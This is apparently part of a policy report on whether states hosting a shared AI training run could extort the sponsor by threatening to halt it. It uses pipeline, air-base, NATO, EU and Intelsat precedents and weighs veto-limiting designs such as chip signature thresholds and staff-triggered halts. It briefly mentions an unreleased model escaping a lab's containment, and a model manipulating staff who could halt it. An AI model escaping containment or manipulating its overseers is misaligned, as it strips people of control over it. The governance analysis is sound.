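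The gas stoppages were much shorter than the oil ones. Oil producers and their customers can often trade elsewhere, whereas gas customers usually depend on one pipeline, and a gas network is harder to restart. The 2009 dispute therefore caused an emergency within days, which put both governments under pressure to end it. A halt late in a close AI race might also end quickly because the delay would be so damaging, though this could just mean that the sponsor gave in to the demands sooner.

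### Pipelines that kept flowing

The TransMed pipeline has carried Algerian gas through Tunisia to Italy since 1983. ESMAP records one stoppage by 2003, which lasted four days and followed a fire in 1997. In *Escalating rivalry between Algeria and Morocco closes the Maghreb-Europe pipeline*, Ghilès (2021) instead describes the flow as never interrupted.

Tunisia tried to get a high price. In early 1977 the Italian state oil company, Eni, reportedly abandoned the pipeline project because of Tunisia's "harsh economic demands". Most of the spending was still to come, so Eni could still walk away without losing much, and the two sides reached an agreement that July.

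The agreement gave Tunisia good reasons to keep the line open. Tunisia took its fee in gas, and by 2001 the pipeline supplied all the gas it used. The Italian buyers owned the rest from the moment it crossed the Algerian border, so Tunisia could not interfere with it to pressure Algeria without also starting a quarrel with Italy. Tunisia also wanted foreign investment, and breaking its word would have frightened investors. The longest delay came from a dispute between Algeria and Italy over the price of the gas rather than transit, which left the line idle for almost two years after it was finished in 1981.

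The SuMed pipeline runs entirely within Egypt, from the Gulf of Suez to the Mediterranean, so it is not strictly a transit pipeline, but Gulf exporters rely on it as they would on one. Egypt owns half of it, and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar own the rest. If Egypt closed the line, it would lose its share of the profits, and exporters could send tankers through the Suez Canal or around Africa instead. In 1993 SuMed adopted flexible tariffs so that it could compete when those routes became cheaper.

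An oil consortium in Azerbaijan protected itself by using two pipelines to the Black Sea, one through Russia and one through Georgia. It negotiated with both countries at the same time, so each knew the oil could go through the other. The Georgian line was expensive, at $574 million, but when the Russian line closed in May 1999, the consortium sent all its exports through Georgia.

The Maghreb–Europe pipeline, which opened in 1996, took Algerian gas through Morocco to Spain. Morocco received 7% of the gas, or its value in cash, under a formula that could not be renegotiated. Algeria and Spain had traded liquefied gas by ship for two decades, so Morocco could not expect to charge more than the pipeline saved them over shipping. The pipeline ran smoothly in its early years, but Algeria and Spain began planning a new route only four years after it opened, according to *In Reverse* (Foreign Policy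 Research Institute, 2023).

At first Morocco avoided relying on Algerian gas and built coal power stations instead. But by 2021, plants that mainly burned this gas made up a sixth of Morocco's generating capacity. The transit contract was due to end that October. In June the head of Algeria's state gas company said it could supply Spain without Morocco (S&P Global, 2021). Algeria then let the contract lapse, citing what its president's office called Morocco's "hostile" actions (S&P Global, 2021), leaving the pipeline empty.

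The direct undersea pipeline to Spain protected Algeria from Moroccan demands, but it also allowed Algeria to cut off Morocco's supply once Morocco needed the gas. A small host that gave up its veto over a training run in return for access to the finished model could later lose that access in the same way.

The successful pipelines were more alike in what the transit state would have lost by shutting them than in their aims or ownership. Tunisia would have lost its own gas and Egypt its profits, and in most cases the oil or gas could have taken another route. ESMAP concludes that pipelines work best when commercial aims drive them, but this is only partly convincing, because Syria's demands in 1970 were largely about money. State ownership doesn't explain the failures either, since governments owned all of SuMed, which succeeded.

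### What the cases cannot tell us

ESMAP chose its pipelines mainly as illustrations and calls the selection arbitrary. Most cross-border pipelines have operated without serious conflict, especially in North America and western Europe. Counting the disputes above would therefore exaggerate how often transit states abuse their position.

Other gaps in the record could hide abuse. Governments and companies often keep transit fees and contracts secret, and a producer that pays after a private threat leaves no stoppage on record. Investors may also have decided not to build the pipelines they expected to be most vulnerable. The study also classes Tapline and the Iraqi lines as failures because of their conflicts and interruptions, although they probably earned back what they cost. A sponsor might similarly profit from a shared run despite paying off several hosts.

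These cases can help identify what restrains a host, but they give no reliable estimate of how likely a host is to make threats.

### How a training run differs

When a pipeline stops, the oil stays in the ground and the producer can sell it later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, oil worth $100 million loses less than $2 million of its value if the sale is ten weeks late. The loss is larger if the pipeline was already full, because it has no room for the missed barrels when it reopens. If they must wait 20 years until the field runs down, they are worth only about $15 million today. But a lead over a rival AI developer may disappear for good within months. In the earlier example, a ten-week halt cost a $100 billion run about a fifth of its value. If no rival is close, the loss is much smaller and the comparison with oil is fairer.

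Safety is a more basic difference between pipelines and training runs. Operators close pipelines for leaks and repairs, but a transit government rarely has a safety reason to keep one shut for months. A rule against interrupting the flow, like the one in the Energy Charter Treaty, therefore reduces safety very little. The same rule for a training run could force a host to let a dangerous run continue. It would also be harder to enforce, since Syria and Ukraine could cite only technical faults, while a host could claim the model itself was a threat.

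Computers are quicker to replace than pipelines. Iraq's pipeline through Turkey opened almost three and a half years after the two countries signed their agreement, and its pipeline to the Gulf took more than five years from the construction contract. Spare machines at existing sites might take over a training run within days or weeks, but a new data centre takes two to three years, which is too long for most runs. Iraq had to accept Syria's 1973 terms for three years before it could stop using the Syrian route. It could wait that long because it expected to export oil for decades.

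Spare computers would not help if a host state had a switch that could stop the whole training run. Syria could close the pipeline on its own territory but had no power over tankers in the Gulf or Iraq's southern pipeline, and those routes limited how much it could charge. A host with a switch that stopped everything would be more like Sudan, which controlled the only pipelines out of South Sudan and asked for about $36 a barrel.

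## Have states traded other vetoes and chokepoints for concessions?

Governments have often traded their consent for concessions, though they have seldom got everything they first asked for. Transit states can stop something physical, but many other vetoes are legal, since a lease may need renewing or a treaty may need every member's signature. A host that can refuse to sign an update for the chips in a shared run would have much the same power.

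Some of the demands concern the matter under discussion, as when a landlord asks for more rent, while others concern something unrelated, like Norland's request to drop a tariff on salmon. Lucas Schramm, writing about the European Union in *A Deal Is a Deal* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), accepts hard bargaining within one policy file as normal but calls it illegitimate to hold an unrelated file hostage. A reader, Victor Loxen, objected in a comment that linking unconnected matters is the core business of politics. Either way, the distinction matters in practice to a sponsor, which can plan for a dispute over its own project more easily than for one over salmon.

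### The rising rent of an American air base

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed airfields near Afghanistan. That December it opened a base at Manas airport, outside the capital of Kyrgyzstan, at a rent of $2 million a year. By 2008 most coalition troops going to or from Afghanistan passed through Manas, and tankers based there flew about a fifth of the refuelling missions over Afghanistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* (2009).

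In *Contracting States* (2009), the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt treat agreements on foreign military bases as incomplete contracts, which the host can reopen once the visiting state has paid for runways and barracks that it can't take home. They also see an advantage in leaving the contract incomplete, because two governments that could never agree on permanent terms may still agree on terms for a few years.

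In July 2005, after the United States criticised its repression of civilians, Uzbekistan ended its basing agreement with the Americans, and some of that base's work moved to Manas in neighbouring Kyrgyzstan. Three months later the Kyrgyz president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, told the Americans to pay far more or close the Manas base. Bargaining theory would predict a higher price once the United States had lost an alternative host. But Bakiyev's government was also new, and *Manas*, a Duck of Minerva blog post on the dispute, attributes the demand to the government's discovery of what the old terms really were.

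In February 2006 Bakiyev said a rent of $200 million a year had already been agreed, according to RFE/RL's *Kyrgyz Reportedly Got Massive Rent Hike For U.S. Base* (2006). In July the two governments set the rent at $17.4 million a year. The United States also pledged $150 million in aid over the next year, bringing the total to $167.4 million, much closer to Bakiyev's figure. It is unclear how much of that aid Kyrgyzstan would have received anyway.

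Bakiyev tried again in February 2009, this time with a better alternative to American rent. At a meeting in Moscow, Russia promised $1.7 billion for a hydroelectric dam and $450 million to support the Kyrgyz budget, and Bakiyev announced that the American base would close. Most officials on both sides denied that the aid depended on the closure. Duck of Minerva points out that whether it did hardly mattered, since the money let Kyrgyzstan manage without the rent either way.

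The American defence secretary, Robert Gates, called Manas important but "not irreplaceable", and offered to consider paying somewhat more, but not an exorbitant amount. In June the two governments agreed on a rent of $60 million a year. The United States also listed $117 million for airport improvements, economic development and other programmes, but it had already budgeted or requested all of that, so the only new money was the extra $42.6 million a year in rent. Russia had paid out its budget support that spring, before Bakiyev changed course, and it never built the dam.

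The first dispute lasted about nine months and the second less than five, and the base kept operating through both. The original agreement let Kyrgyzstan withdraw on six months' notice, so Bakiyev could threaten a closure without breaking the contract or losing income during the talks. The base put more than $64 million into the local economy in 2008, and closing it would have cost Kyrgyzstan most of that. The notice period also gave the United States time to look for other airfields, whereas the sponsor of a training run would have no time to look for alternatives if the host can stop the run within a minute.

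The 2009 agreement had to be renewed every year, so the Kyrgyz government could regularly ask for more. According to NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communication, successive Kyrgyz presidents used Russian pressure and anti-American public opinion as bargaining chips. A later government declined to extend the lease, and the Americans left in 2014, when they were withdrawing most of their troops from Afghanistan anyway.

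Hosts also restrict bases for reasons unrelated to rent. Several NATO allies limited American use of bases on their soil during the 2026 war with Iran. In Inkstick's *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities*, the political scientist Brian Blankenship explains that a host may face retaliation from America's enemies or opposition from its own voters. Paying such a host more might not change its mind, just as money would not reassure a government that truly feared an AI model.

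### Turkey and Sweden's entry to NATO

NATO can admit a country only if every member ratifies its entry. Sweden and Finland applied in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Almost all allies approved quickly, but Turkey objected.

Turkey wanted the applicants to act against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which it regards as a terrorist organisation, to expel people it considered terrorists, and to lift restrictions on arms sales that dated from its 2019 operation in Syria. These security demands had some connection to the decision to admit them, because alliance members promise to help defend one another.

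Turkey, Finland and Sweden reached a deal within six weeks. In their *Trilateral Memorandum* (2022), they confirmed that no arms embargoes remained between them. Sweden promised to change its rules on arms exports to NATO allies and to tighten its terrorism laws further. Turkey then let NATO invite both countries to join, but it still had to ratify their entry, and it used that decision to ask for more concessions.

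Finland joined NATO in April 2023, although it had not carried out the extraditions that Turkey wanted (Polish Institute of International Affairs, *Türkiye Approves Sweden's Accession to NATO*, 2024). Turkey kept Sweden waiting, and Sweden passed a new anti-terrorism law and promised to support Turkey in the EU on trade and visas.

By then Turkey also wanted 40 new F-16 fighter jets from the United States, along with equipment to modernise about 80 old ones. In December 2023 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan openly linked Sweden's entry to the jets and called on Canada to lift an arms embargo, according to the Associated Press' *Turkey links Sweden’s NATO bid to US approving F-16 jet sales* (2023).

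President Joe Biden's administration supported the sale, but senior members of Congress were holding it up, partly over Turkey's human rights record and its disputes with Greece. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* reports that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee expected that he and three other leading members would approve the sale once Turkey had ratified Sweden's membership. Turkey, however, wanted the jets before it gave up its veto.

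The two sides solved this by acting at almost the same time. The Turkish parliament approved Sweden's entry on 23 January 2024, about 20 months after Sweden applied. Three days later Turkey deposited the ratification document in Washington, and within hours the State Department notified Congress of a $23 billion sale of fighter jets to Turkey. Lee (2024), in *U.S. approves sale of fighter jets to Turkey and Greece*, reported that the department also approved an $8.6 billion sale of more advanced jets to Greece at the same time.

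Turkey therefore had an important demand met that had little to do with Sweden. But the concession was permission to buy aircraft that the Biden administration had wanted to sell. Turkey's veto may have helped the administration overcome its opponents in Congress. A host that stops a shared run could likewise find allies in the sponsor's government who would welcome a reason to grant its request.

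After a year and a half of dealing mainly with Turkey, the other members had to wait for Hungary, by then the only one that had not ratified. Its parliament voted to ratify on 26 February, three days after Hungary agreed to buy four fighter jets from Sweden.

### Hungary and EU decisions on Ukraine

Sanctions, some budget rules and each stage of admitting a new member are among the EU decisions that need the consent of all 27 governments. Under Viktor Orbán, who was prime minister until 2026, Hungary, with about 2% of the EU's population, repeatedly used its veto power in decisions about Ukraine.

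Hungary's demands were at first mostly about money. In 2022 Orbán blocked a loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies while the EU was withholding funds from Hungary over weaknesses in its courts and anti-corruption rules. That December the other governments reduced the amount they planned to freeze from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion, and Hungary dropped both vetoes. A year later the European Commission released €10.2 billion to Hungary the day before a summit on Ukraine. There, Orbán left the room so that the others could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, though he still blocked a €50 billion aid package.

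The Commission said it released the money because Hungary had reformed its courts, as the rules required. The timing made many politicians suspect a bargain, but it doesn't prove one. Orbán gained much less from his next attempt. In February 2024, after weeks of pressure from the other leaders, he accepted the €50 billion package without getting any more money released.

Hungary's 2026 veto over the Druzhba oil pipeline differed from these because Hungary had already made a deal. In December 2025 it agreed not to obstruct a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, and in return Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would not have to take part. *EU approves a $106B loan package to help Ukraine* (Cook, Spike and Janicek, 2026) describes how Orbán then went back on the agreement as an election approached. Schramm argues that this was worse than an ordinary veto threat, because Hungary faced no cost from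 the loan and had found no new defect in it.

The loan depended on three pieces of legislation, and only one of them, a change to the EU's budget rules, needed unanimity. The other two passed in February (Euronews, 2026), but the loan to Ukraine couldn't go ahead while Hungary blocked the third. Limiting a veto to a small part of a project does little to weaken the veto if the project can't go ahead without that part.

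In March the EU's leaders offered to pay for repairs to the pipeline, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hungary got the oil it had asked for about two months after it blocked the loan. This was a modest concession for Ukraine, which, OSW notes, had a transit agreement running until the end of 2029. The delay was also useful to Orbán, who was campaigning as the defender of Hungarian households against foreign pressure.

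Belgium had earlier raised a different objection to the same financing. The EU first planned to back the loan with frozen Russian assets. Most of these assets were in Belgium, so it was a host in much the sense used here. The Belgian government feared that Russia would sue or retaliate, and it wanted the other members to share that risk without limit. The others refused and borrowed on the financial markets instead. Belgium's demand concerned the plan itself, and its fear of having to cover the losses was plausible.

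Orbán's successor, Péter Magyar, has also used the veto, although OSW had expected him to stop using it systematically as a bargaining tool. In September 2026, Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026) reported a further delay to Ukraine's membership talks. The new government mainly demanded better rights for minorities in Ukraine, where many ethnic Hungarians live. This demand was relevant to the decision because protecting minorities is one of the EU's conditions for membership.

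Hungary's veto was also partly successful. On 7 October Hungary dropped its objection to two groups of negotiating topics, and Euronews' *Hungary set to lift veto on Ukraine's EU membership talks* (2026) reported that the next phase depended on a minority-rights law in Kyiv. Ukraine changed its minority-language rules, but Hungary kept the last two groups closed (Zoria, *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*, 2026). Membership talks suit this kind of bargaining because each of their many steps needs unanimous consent. A training run whose chips need a new signature every three months would give its hosts similar repeated opportunities to bargain.

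The exemption from the €90 billion loan also set a precedent. In November 2026 a group of prime ministers wanted to stay out of a further €45 billion loan, according to The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe’s Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026). An exemption is better for Ukraine than a veto, but each new exemption means the remaining members must guarantee a larger share of the debt.

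### Vetoes that nobody could buy off

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a court of appeal for trade disputes, the Appellate Body. It needed three judges to hear a case, and the WTO's members appointed judges by consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. As judges' terms ran out, the body fell below three members, and in December 2019 it could no longer hear new appeals.

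The American complaints concerned the court itself. Successive administrations argued that it invented obligations members had never accepted, missed its deadlines, and let judges finish cases after their terms had ended. In 2019 a New Zealand diplomat, David Walker, drafted rules that addressed many of these points. The United States rejected them because it doubted that new rules would restrain judges who had ignored the old ones. It did not propose a text of its own.

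The United States may have acted this way because it sincerely believed that no promise of reform would hold. Or it may have preferred having no court to having a reformed one, since a government that loses a WTO case can now avoid a binding judgment by appealing to a court that can't meet. In that case the United States benefited from the blockage itself, as a host would if it were stalling. Six years after the court stopped working, it still had no judges. The EU, China and dozens of other members agreed to settle appeals among themselves through arbitration instead, but that agreement doesn't bind the United States.

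A joint weapons programme is closer to a shared run, because each partner pays for part of the work and makes components that the others need. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft, in this way. They originally divided the work according to how many aircraft each planned to buy, which gave Germany a third. In the 1990s all four reduced their orders, and Germany cut its own from 250 to 140. This reduced Germany's share under the formula to about 24%, but Germany refused to give up so much work. By then the other partners would have found it hard to continue the programme without Germany. The partners settled the dispute in 1996, when Germany agreed to buy 40 more aircraft, which raised its share under the formula to about 29%.

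Germany could have held out for the work without buying the aircraft, and may have hoped to get it. The formula gave both sides a clear standard for judging the demand and a way to satisfy it that also helped the programme. For the same reason, a shared run could tie each host's share of the computing time to its contribution.

Partners can also stop exports, since each of them licenses the parts it makes. Germany used this power after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, and Britain could not complete a planned sale of 48 Typhoons to Saudi Arabia. Germany dropped its objection in January 2024, saying that Saudi Arabia had shot down missiles aimed at Israel. Britain had wanted the sale badly for more than five years, but it had no obvious concession to offer a government whose objection was about human rights and the war in Yemen. Arms companies began to design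 weapons without German parts. A host that halted a training run on principle could similarly be left out of the next one.

### Which demands succeeded

| Veto | Demand | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyzstan, Manas base, 2005–06 | More rent | 9 months, with the base open | Rent rose from $2 million to $17.4 million, plus aid |
| Kyrgyzstan, Manas base, 2009 | More rent | Under 5 months, with the base open | Rent rose to $60 million |
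| Turkey, Sweden's NATO entry | Action against Kurdish militants | 20 months | Partly met |
| Turkey, Sweden's NATO entry | American fighter jets (unrelated) | Same 20 months | Met |
| Hungary, loan to Ukraine, 2026 | Russian oil (unrelated) | 2 months | Met |
| Hungary, Ukraine's EU talks, 2026 | Minority rights | Still going on in late October | Partly met, and veto partly lifted |
| United States, WTO court | Limits on the judges | More than 6 years | No reform, but no binding appeals either |
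| Germany, Typhoons for Saudi Arabia | None | More than 5 years | Germany dropped its objection |

The unrelated demands did at least as well as the relevant ones, probably because they were easier to meet. The United States could quickly approve a sale of jets, and Ukraine could reopen a pipeline it was already contracted to run. Sweden could not simply hand over the people Turkey wanted, because its courts had to apply Swedish law. Unrelated demands may be less legitimate, but a government that wants a concession quickly has good reason to ask for something the other side can deliver.

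Like the pipeline disputes, these cases can't show how often veto-holders ask for favours, and they involved things that kept most of their value during the delay. NATO membership was worth as much to Sweden in 2024 as in 2022, and Britain and the United States had promised to help protect Sweden in the meantime. If membership had lost half its value with each year of delay, Turkey could probably have asked for more.

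### How Intelsat avoided paralysis

Eleven countries, led by the United States, founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964 to build a global communications network. It launched its first satellite the next year and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. No member managed to use a vote to extort concessions from it, partly because of its rules.

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each Intelsat member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support, and the European members could block an important decision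 if they voted together.

However, the extra support required for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days, and Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply exactly that much. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for two months but could not stop it if the other three sided with the United States. This gave the Europeans some bargaining power, but far less than a permanent veto would have.

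In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Perhaps they seldom disagreed, or perhaps holding out was pointless when the rules would soon let the others proceed. The voting record is consistent with both explanations.

The allies accepted an American majority partly because they had no satellites that could compete. The first agreements were also temporary, and the United States had promised to negotiate new ones. The replacements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began to transfer management of the network from an American company to Intelsat. Like the base agreements that Cooley and Spruyt studied, the 1964 deal was possible because it left the hardest questions for later. The United States got control during the years when it expected to make the most important technical choices, in exchange for having less influence afterwards.

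A chokepoint outside the voting rules was more useful to the Americans. In the early 1970s, they had the only rockets available to Western countries that could put a large communications satellite into high orbit. When France and West Germany wanted to launch theirs, called Symphonie, the United States insisted that they use it only for experiments, so that it wouldn't compete with Intelsat. The two countries accepted, and the satellite flew in 1974. But the condition led European governments to decide that they needed their own rocket, and the first Ariane flew in 1979.

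Intelsat's members also had no way to shut down the whole network. They owned the ground stations in their own countries, so a government that shut its station mainly cut off its own calls. A weighted vote could settle disputes because no member could physically overrule it. MacAskill's design for an AI project gives the United States a majority of votes, as Intelsat did, but adds kill switches that could let a single leader ignore a vote.

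### The closest evidence from AI

The AI cases so far show countries becoming dependent on AI infrastructure that someone else can control, and how one government reacted to a similar dependence. None involves a host extorting its partners in a shared training run.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. The Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and plentiful capital, and their sovereign funds have invested in AI companies' infrastructure. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) warns that host states could gain structural leverage over American decisions if much of the US AI industry came to depend on sites abroad. They might use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and moving the data centres would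 be expensive.

This is the obsolescing bargain applied to AI, but Brookings presents it as a risk to investigate and doesn't estimate its size. The paper also suggests that the leverage might be limited for training in particular, because developers can train a model almost anywhere, whereas data centres that answer users' questions work best near those users. A developer with spare machines at home could therefore move a training run more easily than a service. The Gulf states also depend on the United States for chips, and a host that seized or stopped a cluster might get no more. The danger would grow if developers concentrated their largest training clusters in a few foreign countries, because they could not replace those clusters quickly.

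Host governments sometimes intervene in data centres for ordinary reasons. In October 2026 Finland ordered a pause on Google's AI data centres over environmental concerns, Euronews reported. A sponsor with machines in several countries would have to expect some interruptions of this kind, even from friendly governments seeking no concessions.

War is a separate danger. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones caused structural damage and power cuts at three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East, followed by water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. This was not hold-up, since the attacker was not the host and did not offer to stop in exchange for better terms. Brookings points out that an agreement with the host can't guarantee a data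 centre's physical safety.

The attacks complicate the question of motive, because a government that hosts part of a shared run may want to stop it after an enemy threatens to bomb the site. Such a halt would be sincere, but a treaty that allowed halts only for AI safety would forbid it, since the threat has nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous. Spreading a run across more countries limits what any one host can demand, but it gives an attacker more places to strike.

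The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned a supplier's power over a model rather than a host's. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

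The courts have disagreed about the government's motives. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. The Pentagon's view was that the company was claiming a veto over military decisions. Anthropic's was that it was setting conditions on the use of its own product, and that the government was using its power as a customer to remove them.

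Both conditions that Anthropic sought were about how the military would use the models, so they were closely tied to the contract. The government still treated the company's continuing influence as a threat. If the government objects to an American company having that much influence, it will be hard to persuade to give foreign leaders a switch that could shut down American data centres.

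## Can a veto be limited without making it useless for safety?

Governments might accept another state's power to halt a training run more readily if that power had limits. But any rule that lets a run continue over a bluffing host's objection could also let it continue when a host has found a real danger, because at first nobody can tell a bluff from a real warning.

A limit on the veto can go wrong in two ways. It can allow a needless halt, in which a bluff stops a safe run, or a missed alarm, in which a dangerous run continues after a member has tried to stop it. Abolishing the veto would prevent every needless halt, but a dangerous run could then continue over a member's objection. A limit is worth having if it prevents many needless halts and causes few missed alarms.

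### How many refusals should stop a run?

The most detailed attempt is in an appendix to Aarne and Petrie's paper on flexHEGs, the proposed chips that need regular permission to keep working. They start with a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys the manufacturer puts into each chip. Every approver must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, so that chip owners can't ignore updates.

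Aarne and Petrie let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules when the whole group cannot agree on new ones. This is meant to keep a single approver from using the expiry date as a veto.

Suppose that e of the n approvers must sign an extension. If r of them refuse, n − r are left, and the extension fails if n − r is less than e. The smallest group that can stop the chips therefore has

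b = n − e + 1

members. With three approvers and a majority rule, e is 2 and b is also 2. No state can stop the chips alone, but any two can, and Aarne and Petrie point out that those two could then make demands of the third.

The formula also shows why the dilemma is hard to escape. Since e + b always equals n + 1, each time the members lower the number of signatures needed to extend a run by one, the number of refusals needed to stop it rises by one. This makes both extortion and an honest halt harder.

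The two errors need not change at the same rate, however, because a real danger should persuade more governments than a bluff does. Suppose that one of nine approvers refuses to sign, and each of the other eight decides independently whether to join it. To illustrate with invented numbers, each joins with a probability of 50% if the danger is real and 10% if the refusal is a bluff.

| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals needed to stop the run | Chance that a real alarm stops it | Chance that a bluff stops it |
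|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | Over 99% | 57% |
| 7 | 3 | 96% | 19% |
| 6 | 4 | 86% | 4% |
| 5 | 5 | 64% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.4% | Almost zero |

Requiring three or four refusals looks like a good compromise here, because it prevents most needless halts while still allowing most real alarms to stop the run. But this depends on the other governments being able to see the evidence. If secrecy leaves each of them with only a 20% chance of being persuaded by a real danger, a rule that needs four refusals stops the dangerous run only 20% of the time. Governments also don't decide independently. A bluffing host with three reliable allies can always get four refusals, while an honest host may find that no other member will join it if they depend on the sponsor for their chips.

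Aarne and Petrie's basic design has another weakness when only some approvers are worried. Every approver must sign to tighten the rules, so the one most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules are. Extending the old rules may take only a majority. In that case, five of nine approvers could keep renewing the old rules, and the four who are worried could neither tighten them nor stop the chips.

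If extensions are very easy, an approver could also use them to evade stricter rules. All the approvers might agree on such rules after discovering a danger, and one of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for chips in its own data centres. Those chips would have no way to detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, having chips prove remotely which rules they are running, or building the signing devices so that they cannot approve two conflicting versions. None of these fully solves the problem. A government could claim that the chips running the old rules had been lost in transit, for example, and the design of the signing devices still needs research.

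Supermajority voting is an alternative to giving each approver a veto over new rules. If a change needs k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie give the figure as n − k, which is one too few.) A state with fewer votes risks the others combining to slow down its chips, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Major states would probably insist on enough votes to prevent this, which would restore their vetoes.

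Letting a permission expire is also a slow way to stop a dangerous run. If permissions last three months and a danger can appear at any time, a refusal to renew takes effect about six weeks after the danger appears, on average. One-month permissions would cut the average wait to about two weeks, but a forty-week run would then need nine renewals instead of three, and each renewal is an opportunity to bargain.

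### What could keep running after a permission expires

When a permission expires, the chips need not shut down completely. They could return from their full rules to what Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset, which is simple and fairly restrictive. Small clusters with slow network links might remain free to run anything. Larger ones might still run programs that the approvers had permanently allowed, such as models they had found safe.

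A baseline of permitted uses would greatly reduce the damage that a refusal could do. A state that withheld its signature would mainly stop the development of new models, whereas without a baseline it could also shut down the AI systems that hospitals and banks use. Aarne and Petrie think that a baseline that allowed most everyday uses could even make the extension rule unnecessary.

The sponsor of a shared run would gain less, because the baseline would forbid frontier training. Norland could still stop the run and ask for money. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would not accept being shut out of frontier development indefinitely.

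They also consider a baseline very hard to build into early versions of the hardware. The chip must determine from technical data alone whether a calculation is harmless, although the harm often depends on what somebody later does with the result. It must also verify that it belongs to a small cluster and not to a large one in disguise. Better training methods could eventually make even small clusters dangerous. A baseline that no government can withdraw also can't be corrected, so a model that the approvers had permanently allowed would keep running even after somebody discovered that it was unsafe.

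### Keep running while we argue

Another possible limit would bar a host from stopping the run until someone has heard the dispute. The Energy Charter Treaty, negotiated in the early 1990s, has such a rule for oil, gas and electricity that cross one country on the way to another. Under the text reproduced in Stănescu's *Article 7 Transit*, a transit country in a dispute may not interrupt or reduce the existing flow until a conciliation procedure has ended, unless its contract or the conciliator allows it.

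The procedure begins when one of the countries refers the dispute to the treaty's secretary-general, who has 30 days to appoint a conciliator. The conciliator then has 90 days to find an agreement. If the countries still disagree, the conciliator sets interim tariffs, which they must observe for 12 months or until they settle. The transit country may cut the flow only after that.

According to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Commentary to the Rules Concerning the Conduct of Conciliation of Transit Disputes* (2016), nobody had used this procedure as of June 2016, so it played no part in the gas disputes between Russia and Ukraine in 2006 and 2009. Several governments blamed unclear wording, including the condition that countries must first exhaust every other remedy they have agreed on. Besides, the ban applies to the transit country, and Russia, which made the first cut in those disputes,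 was the supplier. The rule may have discouraged some transit countries from closing a pipeline, but we can't tell without any cases.

The idea behind it suits gas well. If a transit country wants $2 for a service that now earns it $1, the conciliator can set an interim fee of $1.50, and the final settlement can compensate whichever side lost out. Gas delivered on one day is much like gas delivered on another, so neither side gives up anything important by letting it flow.

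Under this rule, a training run can finish before the dispute over it is settled. The conciliator may take 120 days, and Norland's run has 70 days left. The sponsor could therefore have the finished model seven weeks before the interim decision, and Norland would have nothing left to stop. That works well if Norland was bluffing, but if it was right about the danger, the rule would have removed the veto in the one case that justified it, and a refund could not undo the harm.

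A rough calculation suggests letting one state stop the run briefly on weak evidence, but requiring more evidence as the halt goes on. With a rival close behind, a stop-all halt costs about $2 billion a week, so two weeks cost $4 billion. If continuing could cause $1 trillion of damage, a two-week halt is worthwhile if it has at least a 0.4% chance of preventing that damage. A ten-week halt costs $20 billion, so it would need at least a 2% chance.

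The Energy Charter rule fits better if the danger lies only in how people might use the finished model. The members could then let training continue and keep the weights locked while they argue about release. But some dangers arise before release. The model that escaped OpenAI's containment in September 2026 was an unreleased internal research model.

### A halt that lapses

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes short halts that are easy to start and hard to prolong. It assumes a project run by the US government alone, so the halts are meant for worried employees rather than foreign governments. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped at once by telling a designated colleague to halt it. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

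Prolonging the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and a credible threat would go to the project's board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume. Similarly, any production-line worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the line.

Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could halt the run and claim safety as the reason. Staff could instead be allowed only to request a halt, but a review might take too long if the danger is immediate. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the most cautious policy is to let everyone stop the run, and that requiring senior approval for halts longer than an hour should limit abuse. At $2 billion a week, an hour's halt costs about $12 million, which a large project can afford to lose occasionally.

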